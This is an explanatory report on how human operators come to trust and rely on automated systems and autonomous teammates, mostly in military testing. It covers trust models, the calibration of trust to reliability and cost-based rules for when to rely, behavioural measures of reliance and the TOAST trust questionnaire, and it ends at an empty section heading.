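# Trust and reliance on autonomous teammates: what shapes operator behaviour and how to test it

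## The model and its terms

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers study when and why people let a machine act for them, and whether they choose well. These questions became more pressing as machines took over decisions that nobody can follow step by step. Lee and See observe in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical. Operators who cannot check everything a system does must decide how much of its work to accept without checking.

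Operators can rely on a system too much or too little. Over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse, is relying on a system when the operator would do better without it. They describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Under-reliance, or disuse, is not relying on a system when it would do better than the operator, as in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their benefit.

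One model explains the operator's decision as a chain:

> dispositional factors, situational factors, perceived system understanding and perceived performance → trust → reliance intention → reliance

Workload and usability act alongside the chain.

### One operator and one system

A crew member on a patrol aircraft, for example, may have to find missile launchers in a stream of camera images. A target-recognition system scans the same stream, draws a box around anything it classes as a launcher and recommends reporting it. The crew member can accept the recommendation, override it or ignore it. A false report sends other aircraft after a harmless vehicle, such as a farm truck, and a missed launcher may fire.

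Dispositional factors are stable traits that the crew member has before ever seeing the system, such as a general tendency to trust machines or to be wary of them. Situational factors vary with the moment and include haze over the search area, how serious a mistake would be that night, and the crew member's confidence in their own ability to spot launchers.

The next two terms are beliefs about this particular system. Perceived system understanding is how well operators believe they know what the system does, how it does it and where it fails. Our crew member thinks it matches outlines and has trouble with camouflage nets. Perceived performance is how well they believe it does its task, for example that nine in ten of its boxes are correct. Either belief may be false. The system's reliability, the measured share of cases in which it is right, could be seven in ten. Alarcon and Capiola's *Explicating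 the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) sharply distinguishes the cues a machine gives from the perceptions its user forms from them. Trust develops from the perceptions, so a tester who has measured only reliability does not yet know what the operator believes.

Trust is the operator's belief that the system can be depended on when something is at stake. Letting software sort holiday photographs doesn't require trust because little is at stake. Reliance intention is the operator's stated willingness to rely on the system in a described situation, such as the answer to "would you report a launcher based on the system's output alone, at night, through haze?" Reliance is what the operator then does. It is called compliance when the operator acts on a particular box, but it can also occur without a prompt, as when the operator leaves half the picture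 to the system and watches only the other half.

What counts as reliance also depends on how the operator and the system divide the work. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a testing guide from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, distinguishes an operator "in the loop", who acts with the system's help, from one "on the loop", who monitors and may intervene. Our crew member is in the loop. If the system sent its own reports and the crew member could only veto them, reliance would consist of doing nothing, which would look the same as inattention on a recording. Because one system can combine several arrangements, Porter and colleagues want testers to identify the arrangement for each task.

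Workload and usability can each make operators act differently from how they intend. Workload is how much the tasks demand relative to the operator's capacity. Usability is how easily the operator can get the system to do what they want. A crew member who trusts the system may still leave it off because starting it takes six menu steps during a busy search. Lee and See describe operators who lack the time to engage automation they trust and mean to use, or for whom the effort outweighs the gain. Heavy workload can also make operators rely on the system more than they intend, because they drop some of their monitoring and leave the boxes unexamined. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, add that people sometimes rely on automation because they are bored or because the job is too strenuous to do alone, even when they have little trust in the system. Observed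 reliance alone is therefore poor evidence of trust.

### Where the links come from

The order of the chain comes from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who described a sequence from belief to attitude to intention to behaviour in the 1970s and 1980s. Beliefs are the information a person holds, an attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs, and an intention turns into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Lee and See adopted the sequence to clarify a confused vocabulary. The vocabulary is still confused. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than sixty proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

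Many of these definitions refer to different steps in the sequence. Some researchers define trust as an expectation about what another party will do. Others, following Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, which in the chain is reliance intention. Others define it as the vulnerable position itself, which is close to reliance. The choice of definition affects how results should be read. If researchers ask people how willing they are to use a system and call the answer trust, they have measured something one step nearer to behaviour than belief, and will probably report a closer tie between "trust" and use than if they had measured the belief.

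Lee and See say that trust is an attitude, not a belief, whereas Porter and colleagues call it a belief. Both treat it as a mental state that comes before any intention, so a tester can work with either term. Lee and See prefer "attitude" because they hold that trust is ultimately an emotional response, which reasoning about the evidence influences but does not fully control. A crew member may know the system's exact hit rate and still feel uneasy about the system. This is a good reason to measure trust separately from beliefs about performance, even if trust is defined as a belief.

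Lee and See group the content of those beliefs under three headings. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, predictability and ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A system that finds launchers by outline and was designed for open desert might have a good record and still be unsuitable for use in a forest. The headings come from research on trust between people, where the corresponding qualities are ability, integrity and benevolence. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that a machine has no goodwill of its own, so purpose refers to its designers' intentions.

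Operators also reason from one heading to another. They infer a sound process from a good record, or expect a good record because they know what the designers intended. Lee and See argue that trust based on several headings tends to hold steady, while trust based on only one can collapse. If a crew member knows only the hit rate, one bad night may be enough to destroy their trust. A crew member who knows that nets defeat outline matching can attribute the same bad night to the nets.

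Researchers at IDA use two factors instead of three. Porter and colleagues treat how well the system performs and how well the operator understands it as proximate causes of trust, and relying on the system in real situations as a distal effect. Wojton, Porter and colleagues found the same two factors in people's answers to the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a nine-item questionnaire. Perceived performance corresponds to Lee and See's performance, and perceived understanding covers process and much of purpose. The two factors leave out whether the system's goals match the operator's, which matters little for a box-drawing aid but may matter more for a system that chooses its own tasks.

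The dispositional and situational factors come from Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 framework, which McGrath and colleagues describe in detail. The framework divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Situational trust varies with the environment (task difficulty, workload, risk) and with the person's passing states, such as self-confidence, mood and attention. Learned trust comes from experience of how the technology performs. The chain instead treats trust as a single quantity with several causes, which makes testing simpler because the tester can measure that quantity and examine what changed it.

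Self-confidence and workload both shape trust in Hoff and Bashir's framework, but they come after trust in Lee and See's. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's review of the research, reports that in Lee and See's framework self-confidence combines with trust to form the intention, and workload then combines with the intention to produce the action. The chain follows Hoff and Bashir in listing self-confidence among the situational factors, but is closer to Lee and See in treating workload separately.

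Self-confidence could lead a veteran crew member to override half of the system's boxes in two ways. It may lower their trust in the system, in which case a trust questionnaire should show this and evidence of the system's successes might help. Or it may act directly on their intention to rely on the system, in which case they may trust the system a good deal but trust their own eyes more. Comparing the veteran's hit rate with the system's would then be more useful than providing more evidence about the system. Distinguishing the two cases requires separate measures of trust and self-confidence.

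Alarcon and Capiola would add more arrows to the model. Their own model keeps the usual order, from perceptions to attitudes to behaviour, but allows attitudes other than trust to lead to behaviour. In their account, individual differences act in three ways: they serve as information when the operator has little else to go on, they alter how the operator processes new information, and they affect behaviour directly. The third effect would add an arrow from disposition to reliance that bypasses trust.

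The chain takes its order from Fishbein and Ajzen, the place of trust within it from Lee and See, the dispositional and situational inputs from Hoff and Bashir, and the pair of beliefs about the system from the IDA researchers. Support for one arrow does not carry over to the next. The arrow from trust to reliance is especially open to doubt, since Porter and Fealing found no correlation between TOAST scores and reliance in their experiment. The chain also leaves out change over time. Operators' beliefs change as they gain experience from relying on the system, so an operator who never switches it on learns nothing that could change their mind.

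### Why calibration is the aim

Calibration is the match between the operator's trust and the system's reliability in each condition. Razin and Alexander, writing from IDA and the Pentagon's operational test office, note that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, while the tester's job is to find out whether that trust is calibrated.

Their main case is the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system. In the 2003 Iraq war it intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks, conclude that these were not missiles and stop the engagement. They did not, because their training had taught them to trust the system even when it reported something odd. Razin and Alexander stress that many things contributed and that the absence of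 any one would have prevented the deaths. Still, more trust could only have made matters worse. Confidence from earlier successes had carried over to a condition that the Army had barely tested. Before the war it had run a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. The war brought tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features that no test had included.

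Too little trust also causes problems, even when crews are ordered to use a system. Porter and colleagues note that crews leave behind, turn off or ignore many pieces of fielded equipment, whatever the operating concept requires. They therefore advise testers to be sceptical of the argument that trust is irrelevant in the military because crews must use the equipment they are given.

If the aim is calibration, a drop in trust can be a success. Razin and Alexander call it a myth that transparency (the information a system gives about its goals, reasons, confidence or expected results) automatically increases trust. Operators ought to lose trust in a transparent system that performs badly. Explanations can also mislead, by oversimplifying what the system did or by reassuring people who never read them.

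The words "condition by condition" matter in the definition because trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in each condition. Porter and colleagues point out that people commonly answer "do you trust the system?" with "it depends", and they recommend measuring trust for each task and condition. As an invented example, suppose the target-recognition system is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of hazy ones, and four images in five are clear. Its overall reliability is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. A crew member who expects 88% in both conditions is right on average, but 7 points too low for clear images and 28 points too high for hazy ones. A single question about trust in the system would not reveal either error.

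Lee and See use three terms to describe how trust can fail to match capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if the crew member's estimate of reliability falls only from 85% to 80% while actual reliability falls from 95% to 60%. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or modes rather than to the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. The Patriot crews seem to have lacked mainly functional specificity, since they extended the trust the system had earned in one job to another.

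The National Academies committee cites conflicting studies and concludes that calibration alone is not enough for superior performance. Matching trust to reliability makes little difference when the operator and the system tend to fail on the same cases. If the crew member misidentifies nets as often as the software does, knowing that the software is weak on nets doesn't help, because the crew member's own judgement is no better. The committee also notes that relying on a system that is worse than the operator can be the right choice when it frees the operator for something more important. Calibration usually leads to better decisions about reliance, but those decisions still need to be tested separately.

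### Tools and teammates

Porter and colleagues use the word "teammate" more narrowly than manufacturers do, only for a system that meets three conditions. The system and its partner must each be able to affect the situation the other has to deal with. They must be working towards a common higher-level goal. They must also coordinate, which means that each changes its decisions in response to what the other does. Coordination requires the system to include its partner's actions in its picture of the situation, but it does not require explicit joint planning.

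Porter and colleagues think most systems fail, and they illustrate this with an imaginary robot wingman. The aircraft keeps formation with a human pilot, attacks the targets the pilot picks and warns of threats. It would be hard to build, yet they compare it to a glider on a tether that carries extra weapons and a missile-warning system. It does its assigned tasks without reference to the mission they serve, whereas a human wingman would take on a different task if circumstances called for it.

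By these tests the launcher-finding system is also a tool, because it draws the same boxes wherever the crew member is looking. An autonomous teammate makes its own decisions within a task, shares a goal with the operator and adjusts to what the operator does. The system would become one if it detected that the crew member was searching the road and turned its own camera to the tree line because the launcher might be there. Testing would then be harder, because a teammate that leaves an area unsearched may have left it to its partner, perhaps sensibly, whereas a tool that does so has failed. The crew member's trust would also affect the system's behaviour, because the system would respond to decisions shaped by that trust.

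Porter and colleagues call reliance the critical outcome of trust, the behaviour that testers ultimately care about. McGrath and colleagues think this is too narrow for teams. They describe a team of humans and AI as working on a shared objective that neither side could reach as well alone, over repeated interactions in which each responds to the other's feedback. Trust in such a team has to support a continuing working relationship as well as appropriate reliance. In all-human teams, trust reduces the time members spend checking on one another and gives them a basis for communicating. The National Academies committee also criticises research that studies trust only through reliance and compliance. It proposes cooperation as a further measure, meaning that members give up some individual benefit for the good of the team. One sign of cooperation is the "strain test", in which a member gives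 up time or resources to help another. The committee adds that people may distrust a system, even if it performs well, because it acts on wider information than they have and so seems to pursue different goals.

IDA's position is closer to this than it looks, since Porter and colleagues describe trust as the "glue and grease" of an effective team. Testers lose little by treating reliance as the outcome for a tool, but the objection has force for a teammate. A crew member might accept and reject the right boxes yet stop telling the system which areas they have already searched, which would make the team worse without affecting the reliance record. It is much less certain how often this happens with machines. McGrath and colleagues argue largely from research on human teams, and the committee lists cooperation among the things that still need study. For now, a tester has good reason to record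 what operators share with a true teammate, and when they go out of their way to help it, in addition to the reliance data.

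## Deciding how much reliance is right and recording what operators do

Testers need to work out what operators should have done before judging what operators did. A crew member who accepts 80% of the target-recognition system's boxes may be accepting too many on a hazy night and too few on a clear one, and a tester cannot tell which from a trust questionnaire. So it makes sense to start test planning with reliance and turn to trust afterwards.

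### What counts as reliance

The behaviour that counts as reliance depends on how the operator and the system share the task. Porter and colleagues describe three arrangements besides operator in the loop and operator on the loop. The table lists all five, with the relevant behaviour for each.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Behaviour that counts as reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in the loop | The operator chooses and acts with the system's help | Acting on a recommendation, or leaving part of the job to the system |
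| Operator on the loop | The system acts; the operator monitors and can step in | Letting the system's action go ahead |
| Operator initiates the loop | The operator gives an order and then pays the task no attention, as with a fire-and-forget missile | Giving the order and not going back to check |
| Operator out of the loop | The system does the task without any human involvement | None during the task; someone relied on the system by deploying it |
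| System on the loop | The operator does the task; the system monitors and takes over in certain conditions, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does in an aircraft | Leaving the system switched on, letting a takeover run its course, or working closer to the limit because the system is there |

The last of these behaviours is easy to miss. A pilot who flies lower because the aircraft will pull itself up is relying on a system that may never activate, so the tester would have to compare flights with and without it. Operators on the loop who do nothing may not be paying attention, so the tester needs some evidence of monitoring, such as which images they opened or how long they took to stop an error the tester planted.

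Porter and colleagues note that an operator may end up supervising a task that designers intended to hand over completely. A tester who went by the design would then record full reliance even though the operator was checking every result. The abbreviation OOTL also causes confusion, because Porter and colleagues use it for "operator on the loop" while the National Academies committee uses it for "out of the loop". It is safer to write the words out.

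### A rule for when to rely

A simple comparison of costs gives a standard for each task and condition. Let *m* be the probability that the operator is right when working by hand, *s* the probability that the system is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the extra cost of doing the work by hand. Relying on the system costs (1 − *s*)*L* on average, and working by hand costs *c* + (1 − *m*)*L*. Relying is therefore cheaper when

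> (1 − *s*)*L* < *c* + (1 − *m*)*L*, or (*m* − *s*)*L* < *c*

If the operator is more accurate than the system, this means relying when *L* is below *c*/(*m* − *s*). If the system is at least as accurate as the operator, relying is better however serious an error would be.

Suppose the crew member is right 95% of the time and takes one minute to check an image by hand, so *m* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, measured in minutes of search time. In thin haze the system is right 90% of the time, and the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20 minutes. In thick haze it is right 60% of the time, and the threshold falls to 1/0.35, or about 2.9 minutes. If an error is as bad as losing ten minutes, relying on the system in thin haze loses an average of 0.10 × 10 = 1 minute per image, compared with 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 minutes when checking by hand, so the crew member should rely on the system. In thick haze, relying on it loses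 an average of 4 minutes and checking by hand still loses 1.5, so the crew member should check by hand.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the same threshold. They build on a model from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), in which a rational user either accepts the system's recommendation without effort or spends effort to solve the task. In their version, *L* is the reward the user loses by being wrong plus the penalty for the error.

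A perfectly rational and well-informed person will sometimes accept advice from a system less accurate than they are. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and see it as a problem, which is right if only the accuracy of the decision matters. But the minute saved on each image may be worth more to the mission than the accuracy lost.

The operator can make the wrong trade when their stakes differ from the mission's. Say an error in thin haze loses the mission the equivalent of 50 minutes of search, while the crew member expects only a mild reprimand, which bothers them about as much as five minutes' extra work. The crew member's *L* is 5, below the threshold of 20, and the mission's is 50, so the crew member will rely on the system when they should check for the mission's sake. A tester should set *L* and *c* by their effect on the mission, and then find out what the operators stand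 to lose.

The threshold is also less exact when the operator and the system are close in accuracy. If a tester estimates *s* = 0.90 from 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. Even with *m* known exactly, the threshold could be anywhere from about 8 to nearly 200. An estimate of 0.60 from the same number of images gives a threshold between about 2.2 and 3.9. In thick haze the rule gives a firm answer for most stakes, but in thin haze neither choice is clearly wrong over a wide range of stakes, and a tester shouldn't mark operators down for either within that range. Holstein and colleagues add that effort and human accuracy are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks, so *m* and *c* are uncertain as well.

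The rule gives every error the same cost, although a missed launcher may do far more harm than a false report. Testers can deal with this by giving each kind of error its own rate and cost. Using the system also takes effort, so *c* should be the cost of manual work minus the cost of working through the system. If the system is slower than working by hand, *c* is negative, and a system that is also less accurate than the operator is never worth using. The rule also ignores the skill that operators may lose by relying on the system for months, and any legal or ethical duty to oversee a decision personally.

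### The right amount of reliance on the wrong cases

The rule uses average accuracy in a condition, but operators can sometimes do better by judging each case. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors, which nobody can spot, from systematic errors, which follow a pattern. If all of the system's errors are random, and leaving effort aside, the operator should always follow the system if it is more accurate than they are, and otherwise never follow it. If the system fails mainly on camouflage nets, an operator who can see the nets should override it there and accept its advice elsewhere.

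Many researchers therefore define appropriate reliance case by case, as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. When a person with a system does worse than the system alone, the person seems to have relied too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which the case-by-case definition counts as relying too much. The definition also judges decisions in hindsight, though accepting a box with a 90% chance of being right may have been a good decision even if the box turned out to be wrong.

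Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree. They compare this with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They then split the shortfall in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

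In an invented example, a crew member and the system disagree about 100 images. Each image either contains a launcher or does not, so exactly one of them is right each time. Thirty of the images show nets, and the crew member is right on 27 of them. The system is right on 57 of the other 70. The ideal policy is to override the system on images that show nets and follow it on the rest, which gives 27 + 57 = 84 correct answers.

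The real crew member follows the system on 90 images and gets 62 right. Someone who also followed it on 90, but made the best use of the ten overrides, would use them all on nets and get about 68 right. Of the 22 correct answers lost, 16 are therefore reliance loss and 6 are discrimination loss. A tester who saw only the total of 62 could not tell whether the crew member needed to override more often or choose better when to override.

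### Comparing the behavioural measures

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of time for which the system is engaged. It suits systems that run continuously, and it can be calculated from a log without disturbing anyone. But it doesn't distinguish an operator who watches every action from one who has stopped looking. It also needs to be broken down by condition, because an operator who engages the system for 80% of a mostly clear night may not engage it at all in haze.

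Delegation is the share of tasks that the operator hands over. Holstein and colleagues used a similar measure in an experiment with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the system's label and its confidence, then chose either to accept the label or to solve the image themselves. With ordinary pay, they accepted 50.5% of labels without attempting the image. A fixed bonus for solving images correctly reduced this to 13.0%.

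However, much of this independence was only apparent, because some participants chose "solve" and then entered the system's label to collect the bonus. The rate of this copying rose from 17% to 45%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. When the bonus applied only to images on which the system had low confidence, acceptance still fell to 19.9%, but accuracy rose to 65.3%. Since accuracy can fall or rise when operators delegate less, a tester needs to know what they did after declining to delegate and whether their answers were correct.

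Compliance is the share of prompts that the operator acts on. It is easy to count when the prompts are boxes on a screen, but it doesn't capture reliance without a prompt. Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the system's, whatever the reason.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that how often an operator agrees with recommendations is a poor guide to the accuracy of the final decisions. Suppose seven of ten yes-or-no recommendations are right and an operator follows seven of the ten, an agreement rate of 70%. If the operator follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If the operator follows all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, final accuracy is 40%. An operator who also follows seven but cannot tell right from wrong advice would average 58%.

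Switching comes closer to measuring the advice's influence, because it compares the operator's answers before and after the advice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the switch fraction is the number of times people changed to the system's answer, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, describe it more loosely as how often people change their initial decision after seeing the advice. If most initial answers agree with the system, dividing by all decisions gives a much smaller number than dividing by disagreements, so a test report should state the denominator. Neither version shows whether switching was a good idea.

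Schemmer and colleagues devised two measures of appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the operator switched to the right answer, out of those where the operator was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the operator kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the system or on themselves.

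Suppose a crew member judges whether each of 200 images shows a launcher, sees the system's answer, and then answers again. The crew member's first answer matches the system's on 140 images, and both are right on 130 of those. They disagree on the other 60, which divide as follows.

| First answer | Advice | What the crew member did | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the right answer | 30 |
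| Wrong | Right | Kept the wrong answer (under-reliance) | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched to the wrong answer (over-reliance) | 12 |

Relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 0.40. The crew member switched answers in 42 of the 60 disagreements, so the switch fraction is 0.70. If they never changed an answer that the system had confirmed, agreement is 182 out of 200, or 91%.

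These figures have to be read together. Someone who switched at random 70% of the time would score about 0.70 and 0.30, so the crew member's 0.75 and 0.40 indicate only a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. Their final accuracy is 84%, against 75% for their first answers and 85% for the system alone. The advice helped them, but they would have done slightly better by accepting all of it. Schemmer and colleagues propose that reliance is appropriate only if the combined performance beats both the person and the system, and this crew member falls one percentage point below the system.

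Combining the two measures into one score can hide what changed. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in plain language to a system's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice, but there was no sign that people got better at spotting errors.

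The two measures are hard to use in practice because good operators and good systems are seldom wrong, so useful cases are scarce. With 8 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for relative self-reliance runs from about 0.22 to 0.61, assuming the cases are independent. Experimenters often add errors to get more useful cases. Schemmer and colleagues used a system with 86% accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews, but chose the 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Their participants received no feedback during the main task. Operators who do get feedback would notice that the system had become worse and might rely on it less, so testers should add errors only in a separate part of the test.

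Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before the advice arrives, and that people may anchor on their first answer. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for one, and 20 used lay participants. For a fielded system, a sensible compromise is to collect first answers in some sessions and let operators work normally in the rest.

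When the system acts and the operator only monitors, the operator gives no first answer to record. The nearest equivalents are the share of the system's errors that the operator stops and the share of its correct actions that the operator leaves alone. If an autonomous teammate works through several steps, the tester may also need to record reliance at each one. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* with 233 people who checked factual claims by verifying their parts. Working through the steps helped people when the system's advice was misleading but did not help overall, and it could lead people to reject good advice if they gave the steps too little thought.

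### Leaving operators free to choose

None of these measures means much if operators had no choice about using the system. Military tests normally require crews to use the system under test, which guarantees data in every planned condition. Porter and colleagues point out that evaluators then cannot see whether crews would have chosen to use it. They recommend combining structured runs with freer ones in which use is optional.

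Applying the cost rule requires runs without the system, which give the operator's accuracy and the cost of manual work, and runs with compulsory use, which give the system's accuracy across all conditions. Optional runs cannot supply these figures, because operators choose when to switch the system on. If they use it only in clear weather, its measured accuracy will be too high. Optional runs measure how much operators choose to rely on the system, which can then be compared with the level given by the rule.

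A 2020 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, illustrates how operators may behave when they can choose whether to use autonomy. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes twelve US soldiers trying out armed robotic vehicles controlled from inside crewed armoured vehicles. Eight soldiers made up the four robotic-vehicle crews, and four operated the crewed vehicles. They trained in simulation and then on the vehicles. In live-fire gunnery, three of the four robotic-vehicle crews scored at least 600 out of 700 points, and the least experienced crew scored 299. Despite substantial training, the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology. The gunnery scores did not measure how much of the work the autonomy had done.

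The soldiers' ratings of the robotic vehicles were low too. On a scale from 1 to 7 for trustworthiness, the vehicles' operators gave them an average of 1.57 and the gunners gave them 3.50. Distrust may have led the soldiers to work by hand, but so may the vehicles' technical faults and the speed limit imposed in autonomous mode for safety. The speed limit reduces what soldiers save by relying on the system, and may even make the saving negative. The faults make the system less accurate, so working by hand may have been the right decision.

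Brewer and colleagues do not report how often the soldiers worked by hand or how well the system would have done on the same tasks. The exercise is therefore good evidence that trained soldiers may decline to use autonomy, but weak evidence of under-reliance. It also gives a reason to record reliance separately for each role. The gunners thought poorly of the vehicles' self-driving even though they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect the gunners had picked up the operators' opinion.

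Test runs in which operators can choose whether to use the system are useful even if crews will be ordered to use it in the field, because crews do not always follow such orders. Porter and colleagues expect trust to matter even when nobody can switch the system off and the operator cannot do its task by hand. An operator in that position can still double-check the output, delay acting on it or keep the system away from difficult cases, so a test of a compulsory system should look for all three.

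Short tests can mislead even when use is optional. New operators may avoid a system because it is unfamiliar, which Brewer and colleagues offer as one reason for what they saw at Fort Carson. They may also watch it far more closely than they will after three months. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, describes an "automation conundrum" in which more reliable automation makes its overseers less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over. If a system makes one error in 200 boxes and a crew member sees 50 boxes per shift, about 78% of shifts will pass without an error. A two-day test would therefore mostly record the caution of people who had not had time to become complacent.

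Porter and colleagues therefore recommend that units use the system for a long period before formal testing begins, with built-in recorders so that testers can also use the data from that period. Raees and Papangelis find that few experiments follow reliance over time, so there is little evidence on how long the period should be. A practical sign that it has been long enough is that the share of boxes the crew opens for a closer look, and the time spent on each, have stopped falling. Errors planted after that point give a much better idea of what the crew will catch in the field.

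## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Reliance alone is poor evidence of trust, so testers also need to ask operators how much they trust the teammate, usually with a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. In a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) describe their validation as highly variable. Validation means checking that people's answers group together as the designers intended, and that the scores relate to other measures as they should.

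Razin and Alexander advise testers to decide first why they want to measure trust. A questionnaire with a single score can show whether an operator trusts the system, while one with several scores can help explain why. Razin and Alexander list TOAST as a short questionnaire with several scores.

### The nine TOAST statements

TOAST has four statements about understanding and five about performance. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The table shows an invented crew member's answers to each statement after a week with the system, and again after a briefing on how often it had missed launchers under camouflage nets.

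| Statement | Part | After a week | After the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the system should do. | Understanding | 6 | 6 |
| I understand the system's limitations. | Understanding | 3 | 6 |
| I understand the system's capabilities. | Understanding | 5 | 6 |
| I understand how the system executes tasks. | Understanding | 4 | 6 |
| The system helps me achieve my goals. | Performance | 6 | 4 |
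| The system performs consistently. | Performance | 4 | 3 |
| The system performs the way it should. | Performance | 5 | 4 |
| I feel comfortable relying on the information that the system provided. | Performance | 6 | 4 |
| I am rarely surprised by how the system responds. | Performance | 4 | 4 |

Each score is an average, so scores also run from 1 to 7. The designers interpret a higher score as more trust. After a week, this crew member scores 18/4 = 4.5 for understanding, 25/5 = 5.0 for performance and 43/9 = 4.8 overall.

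Agreeing with any of the nine statements raises the trust score, so the tester can average the answers without reversing any. But people who tend to agree with whatever they read will look trusting. Porter and Fealing show the statements in random order, which stops one statement from always influencing the answer to the next but doesn't correct for this tendency.

Wojton and colleagues tested TOAST on a sample of people affiliated with the military and a sample of civilians. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer similarly. In both samples, the understanding statements formed one group and the performance statements another, and scores on the two parts predicted scores on related concepts. This is decent evidence that TOAST measures two distinct beliefs, but it doesn't establish that the two beliefs together make up trust, or that the scores predict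 behaviour. Porter and Fealing nevertheless recommended TOAST in April 2022 for any human using any system, including for predicting misuse and disuse. A few months later, they reported that scores in their own experiment did not correlate with reliance.

### Causes of trust and trust itself

In the chain, perceived understanding and perceived performance are causes of trust. TOAST's overall score combines the two and is used as the measure of trust. After the briefing, the invented crew member's understanding score rises from 4.5 to 6.0 and their performance score falls from 5.0 to 3.8. The overall score is still 43/9 = 4.8, even though the crew member has learned that the system is worse than they thought and presumably trusts it less.

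The designers had a reason for including understanding. Porter and Fealing argue that people can trust a system accurately only if they understand its capabilities and limitations and know how well it performs. Someone who lacks either is likely to trust it too much or too little. This is a good reason to measure both beliefs, but it concerns how well founded trust is, while a total score is meant to measure the amount of trust. A crew member who fully understands a bad system has good reason to distrust it, but full marks for understanding will still raise their trust score.

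TOAST is not the only scale that does this. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues published a scale for a tank-spotting aid, based on Lee and See's three headings of performance, process and purpose. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) adapts it to a robot that stacks blocks, and respondents get a higher trust score if they agree that they understand why the robot did the task as it did. A 19-item questionnaire by Moritz Körber is more useful for testing the chain. It is listed as *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about human-robot interaction. It has separate statements about whether the system works reliably, whether the respondent could understand why things happened, and whether the respondent trusts the system, so a tester can examine whether the first two predict the third.

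The TOAST statement about feeling comfortable relying on the system's information is also a problem because it comes close to measuring reliance intention, the next step in the chain. Including it in the trust score can make the link between trust and intention look stronger, because the tester has asked nearly the same question twice. Suppose the five performance statements, including this one, all correlate at 0.5 with one another. If the comfort statement correlates at 0.7 with stated willingness to rely and the other four correlate at 0.3 each, the average of those four correlates at 0.38 with willingness, and the average of all five correlates at 0.49.

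Testers can deal with both problems without changing the questionnaire. They can report understanding and performance separately, treat them as measures of the two beliefs, and measure trust with other questions. When they correlate the performance score with reliance intention, they can calculate the score both with and without the comfort statement. For the invented crew member, leaving out that statement changes the first performance score from 5.0 to 4.75, but the correlation across a group could change much more.

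### The Jian scale and the meaning of distrust

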